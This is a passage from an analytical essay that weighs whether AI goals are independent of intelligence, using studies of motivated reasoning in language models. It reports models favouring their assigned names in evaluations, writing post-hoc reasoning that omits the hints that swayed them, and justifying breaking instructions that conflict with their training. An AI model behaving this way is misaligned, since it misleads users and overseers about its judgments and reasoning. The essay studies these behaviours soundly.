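If Byrnes is right, motivated reasoning could be a by-product of how brains make decisions. A machine that chose its thoughts in a similar way might have the same problem, even if its designers gave it drives that no animal has. A machine with a drive to make paperclips, for example, might avoid thinking about a shortage of wire. This would not be a reason to expect motivated reasoning in machines that are built differently.

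### Moral knowledge without moral motivation

Some philosophers doubt that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. Peter Railton suggested that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a machine that became good at solving problems would probably learn about morality too. Dung accepts that it might, but argues that this would give it moral understanding without making it want to act morally.

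One could reply that real moral understanding includes the motivation to act on it. Moral internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it, or having a reason to. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards internalism. If internalism is true and there are moral truths that a superintelligence would know, it seems the superintelligence would have to be motivated to act on them.

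Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment, not a prediction about behaviour. If a machine declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. The scenario would still be possible and just as harmful.

The reply is convincing against internalism taken by itself, but it leaves Railton's suggestion partly open, because some abilities might be hard to learn without caring about certain things. A child who did not care about other people at all might never pay them enough attention to understand them. Dung agrees that the orthogonality thesis would be in doubt if learning particular abilities required having particular goals, but he thinks the arguments against the thesis have not shown that it does.

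He also suggests that the thesis might hold for machines even if it fails for humans. Engineers specify the reward for many AI systems separately from whatever makes them good at reasoning, and human goals may not be separate from human intelligence in this way. He offers this as a defence of the thesis against human examples of changed goals. But the same difference between people and machines also makes human evidence for the thesis, such as people stubbornly keeping their goals, less relevant.

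### Human experiments repeated on language models

Researchers can also test machines directly for motivated reasoning. Most of this work uses language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four experiments on political opinions, which originally had 8,558 human participants.

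In one study, people read about an American energy law and rated their support for it. Some learned where the parties stood and expected to justify their party affiliation later, which was meant to encourage them to side with their party. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to encourage them to be accurate. The first group moved towards their party's position, while the prompts to be accurate made no difference. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information and questions, without asking them to play any particular person.

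If the models responded as people did, the versions of the experiment that raised human support should also have raised the models' support. The researchers checked this with Kendall's tau, which compares the versions two at a time. Tau is 1 if people and the model put every pair in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and about 0 if their orderings are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.5 means they agreed on three-quarters of the pairs.

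In 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, the model too often failed to give a rating. In the other 22, tau ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and only three values were statistically significant. Pate and colleagues concluded that the models do not reproduce human motivated reasoning.

This does not show that the models reason without bias. Asking a model to justify its party affiliation can hardly work as it does with a person, because the model has no party to be loyal to. The measure also mixes the effects of motives and information, so a model could fail to match people because it responds differently to the arguments. The two experiments that also asked about the strength of the arguments provide some evidence of this. People's opinions closely followed their ratings of the arguments on each side, with tau values of 0.79 and 0.90. The models' opinions followed their own ratings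 less closely, with values from 0.19 to 0.77, even though the models had no obvious reason to favour a side.

Models can behave more like partisans when researchers give them personas. Dash and colleagues (2025) found human-like motivated reasoning in models given personas, including political ones. Pate and colleagues did not find the human pattern when they added demographic descriptions, though they tried this with only some of their models and in one of their experiments. Even when personas do produce motivated reasoning, the result is hard to interpret, because a model told to answer as a committed conservative has to reproduce the biases of committed conservatives to do the task well.

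### Preferring an assigned identity

Self-preference seems closer to the self-interested motives that Trivers described. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, looked for it in 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the basic task, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", and had to write either its own name or a rival's after each.

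On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude strongly favoured their own names. On average, between 87 and 98 percent of their choices paired their own name with a pleasant word or the rival's with an unpleasant one. But GPT-4o showed no preference when the researchers used the API, the interface for programmers, probably because the websites add hidden instructions that include the model's name and the API does not. When GPT-4o was asked, without such instructions, which version of Claude it was, it readily named one.

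The researchers could therefore give the same model a true name or a false one and see what changed.

| Name given to GPT-4o | Choices favouring GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| ChatGPT | 94% |
| Gemini | 0.2% |

Models even favoured a made-up model called Kingo when the instructions gave them that name. The names also affected more practical judgments. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to evaluate a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another. When it was named ChatGPT, it rated the candidate who praised GPT 5.17 out of 7 on average and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When it was named Gemini, it slightly favoured the one who praised Gemini, by 5.12 to 5.05. The models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned name in 20 of 24 comparisons involving job candidates, security software and medical chatbots.

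Lehr and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The first was that mentioning a name is enough to make a model favour it. But the instruction "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT", and often made the model favour the rival. The second was that the model was playing a role. When the researchers told the models to be neutral and unbiased, the preference for the assigned name barely weakened, which they took as evidence against role-playing. This evidence is not very strong, because an instruction to be fair does not cancel the instruction to be ChatGPT, and a model could keep playing a ChatGPT that rates itself highly.

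The models also paired words such as "me" with pleasant words when they had no assigned name. Lehr and colleagues therefore think that models start by associating the self with what is good, and that a name then directs this association at a particular target. They may be right, but a system could learn the association from text without wanting anything, because people usually write favourably about themselves. The researchers deny that their results imply sentience or agency.

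A model's preference for GPT over Gemini can reverse when one sentence is changed, so it is not a lasting goal of promoting GPT. Ruth, by contrast, would not start hoping that a rival got the director's job because someone handed her the rival's name badge. The models could still have a lasting tendency to favour whatever counts as "me", as an animal looks after itself without needing to know its name. To show that this tendency is a goal, researchers would have to find models giving something up for it.

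### Answers settled before the written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can be post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after internally settling on an answer. Haidt thought that human moral reasoning also usually comes after the judgment. Post-hoc reasoning is easier to study in models than in people because researchers can record a model's internal activity at every step.

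Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether some social behaviour was acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Just before a model began to write its reasoning, the researchers recorded its internal activity as a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and used the difference between the two averages to score new questions.

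To measure how well the scores predicted the final answer, they took one question the model would answer "yes" and one it would answer "no", and found the probability that the first had the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5. The probability was about 0.99 or higher in every model for anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction.

Logic was also where written reasoning helped most, raising the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65 to 90 percent. So when the models could not work out an answer beforehand, they often seem to have done so while writing. Even an answer that the researchers could predict could still change. When the researchers replaced the models' reasoning about anachronisms with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers.

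Cox and colleagues also changed the internal activity of a model to push it towards the opposite answer. The model often gave that answer, and sometimes invented facts to support it. In one case, it justified a wrong answer about sport by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In others, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. But the researchers were still changing the activity while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly rather than by changing an earlier commitment. They also tested one model trained to reason at length before answering. They had some success predicting its answers but little success changing them.

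These results show that written reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. They do not show motivated reasoning, because an explanation can come after an answer even when there was no wish for that answer. For example, someone who hears that Napoleon used a telephone knows at once that it is false and explains why afterwards, but she has no preference about whether it is true.

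Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, came closer to testing for outside influence on a model's answer. They gave three models multiple-choice questions from four standard tests, with and without a hint that a certain option was right. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, a label marking an option as correct, or an earlier answer that the researchers had falsely attributed to the model. They called the reasoning motivated if a model switched to the hinted option. The false earlier answer was the most effective hint. This resembles the choice blindness experiments, in which some people defended opinions they had never given.

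The researchers then looked at cases where the written reasoning did not mention the hint. They used a model's internal activity before the reasoning began to predict whether it would switch, with a score of 0.65 to 0.82 on the same scale as before. This is clearly better than chance, but many outcomes could not be predicted.

"Motivated" is a misleading word for these switches. A student who changes her answer because an expert disagrees with her may only want to be right. She goes wrong if she then leaves the expert out of her explanation, as though she had worked out the answer alone. That is rationalization, and it can happen without any wish for a particular answer.

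Training can give a model something more like a standing preference. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that models whose training conflicted with their later instructions tended to write plausible justifications for breaking those instructions.

### Motives, imitation and prompts

A model can produce biased reasoning because it has something like a motive, because it imitates how people write, or because the wording of a prompt favours one answer. If a result is an artefact of the prompt, it should disappear or reverse after small changes in wording. The preference for GPT or Gemini reverses with a change of name, and a model switches to a hinted answer only when it is given a hint. Sensitivity to a cue does not rule out a motive, though, because the people who became more confident before an interview were also responding to something the researchers had told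 them. But these people already wanted money before they entered the laboratory, and would still want it afterwards.

Imitation explains the results with personas well, because human writing is full of partisans defending their side. It could also explain why models pair "me" with pleasant words. A model that recommends a worse candidate might be imitating favouritism or might have a motive of its own. The difference may not matter in practice, but it matters for the orthogonality thesis. If a model copied its biases from people, they would be better evidence about its training text than about what intelligence does to goals, and the model would not count as an example independent of humans.

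The preferences that Howe and Carroll studied are better candidates for motives because they came from training rather than from the prompt, and they continued to affect behaviour when the instructions opposed them. But a trained habit can also persist without the model pursuing it for its own sake. A motive should also affect what a model does in new situations, including which evidence it looks for and what it gives up to satisfy that motive.

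None of these studies tested whether more capable models are more likely to revise what they prefer. Engineers could test this by training models of different ability to prefer different things, whereas psychologists cannot assign people final goals at random. They could train some models to favour trains over buses and others the reverse, then have all of them examine the arguments on both sides and choose again. If the more capable models moved towards the same preference wherever they had started, that would count against the tendency reading, unless they had simply learned that preference from the same text. If they kept their assigned preferences, or changed them in no consistent direction, that would support the tendency reading more directly than evidence of human rationalization can.
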